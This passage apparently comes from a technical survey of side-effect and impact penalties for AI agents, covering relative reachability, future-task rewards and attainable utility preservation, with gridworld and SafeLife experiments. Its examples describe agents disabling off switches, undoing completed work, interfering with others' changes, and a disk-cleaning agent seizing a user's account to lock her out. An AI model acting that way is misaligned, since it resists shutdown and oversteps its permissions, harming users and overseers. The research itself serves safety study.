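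In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave any share of some farmland for highways, and can later pave more but never less. The better the information she expects, the less she paves now. If she learns that highways are the better use, she can pave a spare acre then, so she loses nothing in the later period by having kept it. If she learns that farms are the better use, she can keep farming it. Since bad news for farming can't make the spare acre worth less in the later period than a paved one, news that might go strongly either way raises its value on average.

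Epstein's theorem generalises this. Let *J*(*x*, ξ) be the highest expected utility someone can achieve after first choosing *x* and later holding beliefs ξ. Better information spreads her possible later beliefs more widely around her present ones. If the slope of *J* with respect to *x* is convex in ξ, this raises the average slope and she chooses a larger *x*. If the slope is concave, she chooses a smaller *x*. If it is neither, better information can lead her to choose a larger or smaller *x*.

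The prospect of learning more about investment returns can lead a person to spend either more or less now, even though money spent cannot be recovered. Epstein considers someone who consumes in three periods and learns about the return on her second-period savings just before she makes that investment. Better information makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save more. It also makes her better off in future for any given amount of savings, which is a reason to spend more now. Which reason is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how much she dislikes gambles over a given share of her wealth and, in this model, how much she dislikes uneven consumption over time.

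Suppose first-period savings earn nothing, she doesn't discount the future, and the later investment will either quadruple or lose three quarters of its value, with equal chances. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, she saves 71.9% of her wealth if she will learn nothing before investing and 73.8% if she will learn the return. With a relative risk aversion of 2, she saves 71.1% without the information and 70.3% with it, so expecting to know more leads her to keep *less* in reserve. Better information reduces what she will give up today for a better menu later. More savings would still give her a better menu, so she doesn't violate monotonicity.

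Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) find a related condition for a product that may turn out to be toxic. Expected scientific progress leads people to cut consumption early only if their prudence, a measure of how strongly uncertainty makes them hold back, is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. When relative risk aversion is constant, the condition requires it to be below 1, Epstein's dividing line for savings. In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich derive a general ambiguity result and identify all the kinds of model to which it does not apply.

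Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think economists have exaggerated the exceptions to the effect. They accept the savings case but attribute it to an unwillingness to shift consumption between periods, which they call somewhat special. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) also reports that the effect fails when willingness to shift consumption is low. Narain and colleagues reject another of Epstein's apparent exceptions, in which a firm orders machines now and hires workers after it learns more about prices. Better information can lead this firm to order more machines or fewer, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. Narain and colleagues measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can still produce, and they find that the firm moves towards the wider range in both cases.

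Their defence works for that measure, but it is no longer about menus. More machines raise both the lowest and the highest output the firm can reach, so the range with more machines neither contains the range with fewer nor is contained by it, and monotonicity doesn't rank them. The savings case is harder to explain away, because whatever a person could do later with less money she could also do with more.

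### When delay is irreversible too

So far, preserving the forest has left the planner free to develop it later on the same terms. Suppose instead that the developer will withdraw for good if the planner refuses now. Preserving is then worth only 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, however much she learns, because she can't act on bad news about the forest. Even a small loss from delay can make developing now the better choice. If later development would yield 0.85 instead of 1, preserving with full learning would be worth 1.995, just below the 2 from developing now.

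In pollution control, inaction is often irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann (1986) call this a sin of omission. They define a critical period as one in which, if the authority doesn't act, it expects that acting later will never be worthwhile, whatever it learns. Later information is then worthless if the authority waits, but if it controls pollution now, it can use that information to decide whether to relax the controls. Expecting to learn more therefore strengthens the case for acting now. If a lake could withstand another period of pollution, however, information has value whether the authority acts now or waits, and may favour either choice. Even the extinction of the lake's trout need not make a period critical, if the trout matter little compared with the authority's other aims. And a polluting steel mill that could be turned into a bowling alley still counts as irreversible if nobody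 expects the conversion ever to be worthwhile.

Pollution controls can also be hard to reverse, since firms don't get back what they spend on equipment. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) considers a policy that costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. The pollutant does $20 of damage per ton per year, and in ten years this will turn out to be $10 or $30, with equal probability. Adopting the policy now is $0.5 billion better than never adopting it. Waiting ten years is better still, because it saves $1.330 billion in expected costs and adds only $1.243 billion in expected damage. These figures assume that 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1% does, waiting adds $1.492 billion in damage, and it is better to act now. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims writes that the irreversibility of the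 spending is often stronger than that of the environmental damage.

An agent told to free disk space can face the same problem. If the disk will fill up tonight and ruin a long calculation, waiting for the user to clarify what she wants also destroys something.

### What an agent would need

To compute the premium, an agent needs a prior over what people will turn out to want and how much each outcome would matter to them. It also needs a way to learn their wishes before the later choice. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli assume both for the assistant they study, which learns its goal only after it has acted. Several proposed methods penalize an AI agent for what it makes unreachable, without any explicit learning.

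Both requirements matter in the disk example. Suppose the agent will write the user's next report and assigns probability 0.3 to her wanting A, which needs the archive, and 0.7 to her wanting B. The right report is worth 1, and she will never want C, the agent's own jobs. The agent compresses the archive, because doing that and then hearing from her is worth 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, more than either alternative. Deleting the archive is worth 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. Taking over the account is also worth 1.7, because it cuts off her messages, so the agent could still write either report but would have to guess which one she wants.

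This result depends partly on the prior, which gives no weight to C, and partly on the loss of the channel. If the agent could lock the user out and still learn which report she wants, perhaps by reading her email, the takeover would be worth 2, more than any other action. This is because the calculation includes the value of responding accurately to her wishes but not the value of her keeping control of the machine.

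## Relative reachability, a penalty for lost states

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty that doesn't require a prior over people's wishes or a way to learn them. It compares the states an agent can reach now with the states it could have reached otherwise, and penalizes the agent for the ones it has lost. They called the measure relative reachability and tested it in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time.

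### How the penalty counts losses

The reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* depends on how quickly the agent can get there if it tries:

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where *N*<sub>π</sub>(*x*; *y*) is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from *x* to *y*. With a discount factor γ<sub>r</sub> of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Without discounting (γ<sub>r</sub> = 1), *R* is simply the highest probability of ever getting there.

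Let *s*<sub>t</sub> be the current state and *s*′<sub>t</sub> the baseline, the state used for comparison. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set *S*:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

At each step the agent earns its task reward minus β times this penalty, where the designer picks β. Because of the maximum with 0, newly reachable states don't count for or against the agent. Without discounting, the penalty applies only to irreversible losses. The discounted version also penalizes making a state slower to reach.

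Suppose a room holds two vases, each either intact or broken, so there are four states. An agent that breaks the first vase can no longer reach the state with both intact or the state with only the second broken. It has lost two of the four states, so the penalty is 1/2. With discounting, the penalty is (1 + γ<sub>r</sub>)/4, which is slightly less because one of the lost states was already a step away.

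Relative reachability compares states one at a time, so a new option can't make up for a lost one. If the second vase would have broken by default, but the agent saves it and breaks the first, the agent can still reach two states, as many as in the default outcome. The penalty is 1/4 because it can no longer reach the state where only the second vase is broken.

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to replace a simpler measure, unreachability, which is 1 − *R*(*s*<sub>t</sub>; *s*′<sub>t</sub>) and measures only how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Once the agent has done anything irreversible, unreachability is 1, its maximum, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred, so the agent has no further reason to be careful.

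Relative reachability fixes this only in part. If a room has a hundred vases, each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach. The penalty is 1/2 for one broken vase, 3/4 for two and 0.999 for ten, so breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. That could correct the problem, but people would have to provide that feedback.

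### Three baselines

The formula doesn't specify the baseline. An obvious choice is the agent's starting state, which works if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise, this baseline can give the agent a reason to stop changes made by others, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. In their example, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, every state that contains it is out of reach. The agent can avoid that loss by taking the dish off the belt, even though the customer's meal has nothing to do with its task.

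Restoring an earlier state can do similar harm to ordinary files. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer add to it, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. The restoration succeeded but erased the second writer's work.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so rescuing it moves the world away from the baseline. With discounting, the agent then incurs a penalty at every later step, because states with a broken vase take longer to reach. It can avoid further penalties by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna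 and colleagues call offsetting. The undiscounted penalty for losses gives the agent no reason to offset in this example, because it can still break the intact vase later and so has not lost access to any states.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adopted in a revision of their paper, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing *instead of its last action*. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward. At the next step, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

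This baseline misses delayed effects unless the designer adds something. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage has become the default. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future from both states on the assumption that the agent does nothing more. In place of *R*(*s*<sub>t</sub>; *y*) they use a weighted average along that simulated future,

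$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(s_{t+k}; y),$$

where *s*<sub>t+k</sub> is the state after *k* steps of doing nothing. The vase breaks in one simulation and not in the other, so the agent pays for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt.

Inaction can also be a poor baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider it an open problem to design a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control. They add that in a chaotic environment almost any action leads to a very different world from inaction. A large β then stops the agent from acting, while a small one permits real damage along with the harmless changes.

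### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, with estimates stored in a lookup table. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs. They paired each of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, which measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of goals. The results table covers relative reachability with discounting.

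| World | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi on a belt | Takes the dish | Safe | Safe |
| Vase on a belt | Safe | Puts the vase back | Safe |
| Box in the way | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Off switch | Safe | Disables the switch | Not tested |

In the box world, the agent takes the shortest route to the goal by pushing a box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box sideways and can move it again later. The agent can't return to the exact starting state on either route, because it ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability is therefore 1 on both routes, and with this measure the agent took the shorter one under all three baselines. Changing the baseline doesn't fix the agent's indifference to further damage, because that indifference comes from how the penalty measures loss.

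The box world is also the only one of the first three where a penalty helped much. On a scale where 1 is the best possible performance, an agent with no penalty scored 0 there, and relative reachability raised the score to nearly 1. With no penalty, the agent already scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so those two worlds mainly show which penalties make an agent worse.

For each penalty in each world, the experimenters tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent, which represented the designer's true preferences. A designer who had such a score could use it as the agent's reward. The successes are therefore weaker evidence for the penalties than they seem, but the failures are stronger evidence against them, because those penalties failed even at the best value tried.

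### The full disk and the off switch

We can score the disk-space example by treating the three outcomes A, B and C as the states and ignoring discounting. If the agent does nothing, A and B remain available. Deleting the archive loses A, one of the three outcomes. Compressing loses nothing. Taking over the account also loses nothing and adds C, which does not affect the penalty.

| Action | Task reward | Penalty against inaction | Penalty against the starting state |
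| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the archive | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Compress the archive | 0.8 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Take over the account | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

With the inaction baseline, compressing beats deleting once β is above 0.6, but the takeover beats compressing by 0.2 at every β. The stepwise baseline gives the same scores, because the agent acts only once. The starting-state baseline is worse because it gives the agent a penalty of 1/3 for not locking the user out, since at the start the agent could still have taken the account and reached C.

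A longer list of outcomes wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose we added one in which the user is back at work on her own machine. An agent that holds the account could hand it back, so that outcome would still be reachable and the undiscounted penalty would still be 0. The formula counts an outcome as reachable if the agent could bring it about, even if the agent has little reason to do so.

The off-switch world shows the same problem on a small scale. A switch will end the episode before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables it. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing access to states disabled the switch, with or without discounting. Disabling it gave them access to states they would otherwise have lost. Agents also penalized for gaining access left the switch alone, and a later method builds on that difference. All the agents with the starting-state baseline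 left it alone too. Krakovna and colleagues think this was probably because disabling the switch was irreversible. They also report that the loss-only penalties did not cause this problem in another gridworld, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Relative reachability worked in small experiments, but its formula was somewhat ad hoc, as several of its inventors wrote two years later in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In that paper, they start from the idea that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, an agent that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it.

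The agent therefore earns an extra reward in each state *s* for how well it could do an unknown next task:

$$\beta\, D(s) \sum_{g} F(g)\, V_g(s), \qquad \text{where } V_g(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_g(s)}\right].$$

The next task is to reach some goal state *g*. *F*(*g*) is the probability that *g* is the goal, and *N*<sub>g</sub>(*s*) is the number of steps needed to reach it from *s*. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the goal. *D* is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, where 1 − γ is the assumed chance that the task ends at any given step. Older methods that reward an agent for being able to return to the start are a special case in which returning is the only possible future task.

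In this form the reward encourages interference. The paper gives a minimal example with two states. If the agent does nothing, the world moves from the first state to the second and can't go back, but the agent can keep it in the first. The agent has a reason to do so whenever *F*(1st) > (1 − γ)*F*(2nd). At γ = 0.99, doing nothing is optimal only if the second state is at least a hundred times as likely as the first to be the next goal.

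A baseline policy, such as doing nothing, removes this incentive. Imagine a reference agent that starts from *s*′, the state the world would be in if the baseline policy had run from the beginning. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents have reached the goal, so the slower one sets the reward:

$$V_g(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{m}\right], \qquad m = \max\big(N_g(s),\, N_g(s')\big).$$

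If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the reference agent can never complete a task that involves it, and the real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

This provably works in a deterministic world. The extra reward depends on the slower of the two agents, so it can't exceed what the reference agent would earn alone. If the real agent follows the baseline policy, the two are always in the same state, and it earns exactly that much. No other policy can earn more from the extra reward, so the agent has no reason to depart from the baseline except to do its task.

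In a deterministic world the expression above equals the smaller of *V*<sub>g</sub>(*s*) and *V*<sub>g</sub>(*s*′). Relative reachability subtracts that minimum from the baseline's value, which the agent can't affect, so the two methods create the same incentives there when they use the same baseline and weights. They also share the weakness in the full-disk case. The filter removes the extra reward the takeover would earn for C, because C isn't available by default, but the takeover still earns as much for A and B as compressing does, and its task reward is still 0.2 higher.

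Chance complicates the proof. Suppose a person walks into the room one time in ten and knocks over a vase. The agent should let that happen, but should not break the vase itself the other nine times. It therefore has to compare its effect with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not with an average over all occasions. In a simulator, the same random events can be rerun without the agent, but the paper leaves open how to make this comparison elsewhere.

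### The door and the vase

The follow-up returned to a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, because the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to undo the harmful effects of its earlier actions. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, doing nothing would let the vase break, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open. If the agent is instead compared with one that never left the house, it is penalized for the vase only if it leaves the door open, so it closes the door.

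Closing the door is also offsetting, and a baseline that permits it also permits putting the rescued vase back on the belt. The paper's suggested remedy is to reward every state in which the task is complete, so the agent loses reward if it undoes its work. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent the undoing may also outweigh the penalty for new side effects. They add that many tasks have no clear end point, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved.

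The experiments counted interference with the sushi and side effects in four other worlds. The vase in these experiments stands on the shortest path. In the last two worlds, the agent collects coins that disappear when taken, and it can reach them sooner by pushing two or three boxes to places where they can't be moved again. The figures are averages per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
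| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| The same, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding a return to the start was useless wherever the task required an irreversible step, such as taking a coin. Once the agent could no longer return, the reward gave it no reason to preserve anything else. The future-task reward with a baseline avoided every problem in the worlds where the researchers could compute it exactly. They also set β more realistically than in 2018, using the highest value that still let the agent finish its task, which requires no hidden score.

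The approximation performed worse as the worlds grew. It still removed about two thirds of the side effects in a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, but that is a small puzzle, and the exact method had already run out of memory at that size.

### Learning which steps can be undone

In its exact form, relative reachability compares pairs of states, and even a folder of thirty files, each present or deleted, has more than a billion states. The method also needs a simulator to compute the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states, or giving partial credit for reaching a similar state, which would require a measure of similarity. Other researchers have tried to learn from experience how reversible an action is, without listing states.

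Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a neural network to give each state a number *h* that tends to rise as time passes. In one version it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t))^2\big]$$

over the steps of an agent that moves at random, where the second term keeps *h* from growing without limit. Walking back and forth can't raise *h* on average, because every step in one direction is as common as its reverse. Breaking a vase can, since random movements never mend one. The agent then pays β times any rise in *h*.

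In a seven-by-seven room with vases, *h* stayed flat while the agent walked around, and it rose abruptly by about the same amount each time the agent broke a vase. The penalty for breaking the tenth vase was therefore roughly the same as for the first, which relative reachability doesn't achieve. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, *h* rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

The method depends heavily on whose behaviour supplies the data. Rahaman and colleagues note that a network trained on the working day of a kintsugi master, who repairs broken pottery, might learn that broken vases turn into whole ones. Random behaviour avoids this problem but explores complicated environments poorly. When they added a clock to the state, *h* also tracked the clock and rose steadily, although most of the jumps remained visible. Computers contain many such clocks, since logs grow and timestamps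 advance whatever an agent does.

Their penalty also has no baseline, so it doesn't distinguish irreversible changes the agent causes from those it doesn't. If a customer eats the sushi, *h* may rise, and the agent would then be penalised as though it had eaten the sushi itself. An agent trained this way could have the same reason to take the dish as one with the starting-state baseline.

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) uses a related test, in which a network predicts which of two observations from an agent's history came first. If the network is always right, the step between them is probably irreversible, and if it does no better than chance, the agent probably goes back and forth. One version penalises steps that seem irreversible and another blocks them. The result again depends on what the agent happened to do, so if the data contained many agents compressing archives and none unpacking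 them, compression would look permanent.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, add that the test looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, applies one threshold to every situation, and can't repair damage already done. They instead record how often an agent gets back to the same state within *K* steps of an action, and penalise actions after which it rarely does. Their agent can also return to its previous state after a bad step. In a small world with a cliff, falls dropped by more than 99.8%.

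In the paper's own tests, most of that gain came from the rollback, which is easy to provide in a simulator. Outside a simulator, an agent that could always restore the previous state would have no irreversible actions to avoid. The method also keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, which brings back the problem of listing them.

An agent could instead use a learned estimate to judge when to stop and involve someone. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise states from which an agent can't recover, values those states below the worst ordinary outcome, and uses the classifier to decide when to request human intervention. People still have to provide some of the judgement, because the classifier needs examples labelled as reversible or irreversible.

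### What later work kept

Few researchers now compute relative reachability itself. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it as background and builds on its successor, attainable utility preservation, but adjusts the penalty's weight during operation to limit how often violations occur. The baselines remain in wider use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts stepwise inaction, which gives the agent no penalty for doing nothing and penalizes each effect only once.

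Other work changed whose future counts. *Be Considerate* rewards the agent for what others could achieve after it finishes. One version caps each person's prospects at their level in the starting state, so the agent loses reward for making someone worse off and gains none for making them better off than they were at the start. Because this version sums these amounts over everyone, the agent may still hurt one person and make up the lost reward by repairing someone else's prospects up to the cap. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also objects that the options protected by the future-task method are the agent's own. It replaces the extra reward with a gate that blocks harmful actions, however much task reward they would earn.

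Two recent proposals for agents that use software tools cite relative reachability as a precedent, but they rely on labels instead of counting states or learning from random behaviour. Waghmare and Sufi have people rate in advance, on a five-level scale, how far each tool call can be undone. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each tool by its effect. It classes sending an email as irreversible because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message.

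## Attainable utility preservation, a penalty for gains and losses

Relative reachability penalizes the agent for losing access to outcomes but not for gaining access to new ones, so it does not penalize taking over the administrator account in the disk-space example. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalizes both and measures the agent's options by goals instead of states. The designer picks some auxiliary goals and uses them only to measure what the agent could still achieve.

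Turner and colleagues imagined a designer who can correct the reward after seeing a mistake. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, she can change the reward to send it somewhere else. But if it has broken an expensive machine on the way, the correction comes too late, because the robot can no longer do what she now wants. Nobody knows the corrected reward in advance, so Turner and colleagues hoped that an agent that stayed able to pursue many arbitrary goals would usually stay able to pursue the right one.

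### The formula

Let *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the attainable value for auxiliary goal *i* if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then pursues that goal as well as possible. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing, written ∅. With *n* auxiliary goals, it receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

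where *R* is the task reward and the designer picks the weight λ. The comparison with doing nothing at each step is the stepwise inaction baseline, which this paper introduced.

Suppose a cleaning robot has two auxiliary goals, watering plants and stacking chairs, and each would have an attainable value of 10 if the robot did nothing for a moment. If it breaks the watering can, the attainable value for watering falls to 4. The average change over the two goals is 3, so the robot loses 3λ of reward. If it instead finds a hose that raises the attainable value for watering to 16, it also loses 3λ.

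These amounts depend on arbitrary units, since multiplying the auxiliary rewards by ten would multiply the penalty by ten without changing the goals. The 2019 version therefore divides the total change by the total attainable value after doing nothing. For the robot this is 6/20, or 0.3, in any units. But the robot could exploit this scaling by building up its abilities gradually. Once its attainable values have doubled, the same change incurs half the penalty, so each gain would be penalized less than the one before. A designer can also divide by the penalty for some mild action instead.

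Neither version needs a separate rule about irreversible actions. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a follow-up by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), considers two states that the agent can move between, in either direction, within *k* steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attainable value of any goal differs between the two states by at most (1 − γ^*k*)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.97, this bound is 1 for a change the agent can undo in one step and 8.8 for one it can undo in ten, while the largest possible attainable value is 33. The penalty for pushing a crate back and forth is therefore small, while the penalty for wedging it in a corner can be far larger.

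### Why gains count against the agent

Penalizing gains helps the designer remain able to correct the agent, though she would normally be glad if it became better at the right goal. Suppose an agent predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing. Once it is off, its attainable value is zero for every auxiliary goal, so hiding somewhere in the factory raises its attainable value for all of them. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage hiding. With the absolute value, the agent incurs a large penalty for hiding, and also for switching itself off when people would have left it running.

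The penalty thus treats any action that makes the agent better able to achieve many goals as taking power, so the designer doesn't need to list specific things such as passwords, money or off switches. Turner's later theorems use a measure called POWER, which is also based on the idea that the average value an agent can attain across many goals measures its power.

The penalty can miss most of a gain if it compares the action with a single step of inaction. Suppose the only auxiliary goal pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, and people will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. At γ = 0.996, the agent can collect 250 if it disables the switch now. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch and collect 249, so the penalty for acting now is only 1. An agent with a model of the world can instead simulate waiting until after the shutdown, which raises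 the penalty to about 250.

Some later work drops the penalty for gains. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, for example, averages only the negative changes. In 2022, Turner and colleagues evaluated attainable utility preservation in their model of an assistant that learns its goal late. Their theorem doesn't support penalizing gains either, because the model leaves out people's need to correct the assistant.

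### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small rooms. They used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The table shows whether each agent achieved the best outcome in each room.

| Side effect to avoid | Full method | Losses only | Inaction baseline | Relative reachability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
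| Bumping into a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disabling the off switch | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent with no penalty failed in the first three rooms and passed in the last two.

Relative reachability failed in two rooms, but the middle columns suggest that measuring states instead of goals had little to do with it. In this test, relative reachability counted only losses and used the inaction baseline. Attainable utility preservation also disabled the switch when it counted only losses, and put the vase back when it used the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass in all five rooms with their baseline and the absolute value. The advantage of auxiliary goals is mostly practical, since the agent has to learn one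 set of values per goal instead of comparing every pair of states.

The agents in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the room. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, disabled the off switch unless λ was above 1, and at that weight it was useless for ordinary tasks. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty for finishing is exactly 1. The agent therefore receives 1 − λ for completing the task, which is negative when λ exceeds 1, so it prefers never to finish. Even with the full method, the best outcome in the off-switch room was to leave the task undone, because the agent couldn't reach the goal without disabling the switch.

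### Why random goals worked

None of the auxiliary goals mentioned crates or people, yet about five were enough in the crate room. If the attainable values of different goals were unrelated, the designer would have to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that happened to resemble "avoid side effects". Turner and colleagues conclude that attainable values for different goals rise and fall together, much as going for a hike makes it harder to catch a flight or carry out most other plans.

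A rough calculation shows why so few goals can be enough. If we ignore travel time, what the agent can attain for a random goal depends on the best state it can reach. An action that makes half of the states unreachable removes a random goal's best state half the time, so the chance that five independent goals all keep their best states is 1 in 32. Pushing a crate into a corner is this kind of action, because it rules out every arrangement in which the crate is somewhere else.

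The same calculation shows that random goals often miss small losses. If an action cuts off only 1% of the states, five random goals all miss it 95% of the time, and thirty miss it 74% of the time. A user's archive may matter a lot to her but be a very small part of what an agent could do with a computer. For more complicated settings, Turner and colleagues suggest using goals related to the task. For example, an agent that had learned to handle vases and to clean could keep those goals in its next job, where it would lose reward for breaking vases or making a mess.

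### SafeLife

The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect the reward, and the side-effect score measures how much their final pattern differs from the one that would have developed without the agent.

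SafeLife has billions of states, so learning the values of a goal that gives each state its own random reward would take too long. Turner and colleagues instead had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number. They used that number as the reward for the only auxiliary goal, and did not choose it for any connection to green cells. The agent spent a million steps learning the values of this goal, then 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty. They raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1 during this second phase, because if λ is high from the start, the agent settles on doing nothing before it has learned anything useful.

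The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build grey cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

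Surprisingly, a penalty based on one arbitrary number sometimes raised the task reward. Turner and colleagues suggest it may have helped the agent learn faster. The size of the reduction in side effects is less certain than it appears in the table. In separate runs on the first task, the same settings produced 98% of PPO's reward and just over half of its side effects, and results varied with the randomly generated levels. The researchers also tested agents on the same levels used in training.

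With a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value, the agent caused fewer side effects in two of the four tasks but earned less reward. Little changes in those tasks unless the agent disturbs it, so the starting state is a good guide to what should stay the same. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

Using more auxiliary goals helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife the method did poorly with more than two, and Turner and colleagues don't know why. The method still beat PPO on side effects at every setting they tried, including when each episode took place on a new level. But SafeLife has no off switch and no user to lock out, so these results are evidence about ordinary damage and provide little evidence about whether penalizing gains keeps an agent from taking power.

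The evidence in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still comes from small gridworlds and worlds based on the Game of Life. Most later work has changed the penalty's formula or weight instead of repeating these experiments on a larger scale.

### Choosing the weight for the full disk

In the disk-space example, deleting the archive reduces the agent's attainable value for A from 1 to 0. Taking over the account raises its attainable value for C from 0 to 1. Each of these actions changes the attainable value for one of the three goals by 1, and compressing changes it for none of them.

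| Action | Task reward | Average change | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the archive | 1 | 1/3 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Compress the archive | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Take over the account | 1 | 1/3 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compressing wins once λ is above 0.6, which is the 0.2 of extra task reward divided by the average change of 1/3. None of the earlier scores for the agent's own menu made it turn down the takeover at any weight. But at λ = 0.5 the agent still deletes the archive or locks the user out, and the theory gives no reason to choose 0.7 over 0.5. Turner and colleagues say that λ loosely expresses how badly the designer thinks she may have specified the reward, which is hard to turn into a number.

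The threshold also depends on how the designer scales the penalty. With the 2019 scaling, each harmful action produces a total change of 1 and the agent's total attainable value after doing nothing is 2, so the penalty is 1/2 and the threshold falls to 0.4. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists three main limits of the method: it has no principled way to choose λ, it requires computing optimal values for the auxiliary goals, and it provides no guarantee about how often violations occur.

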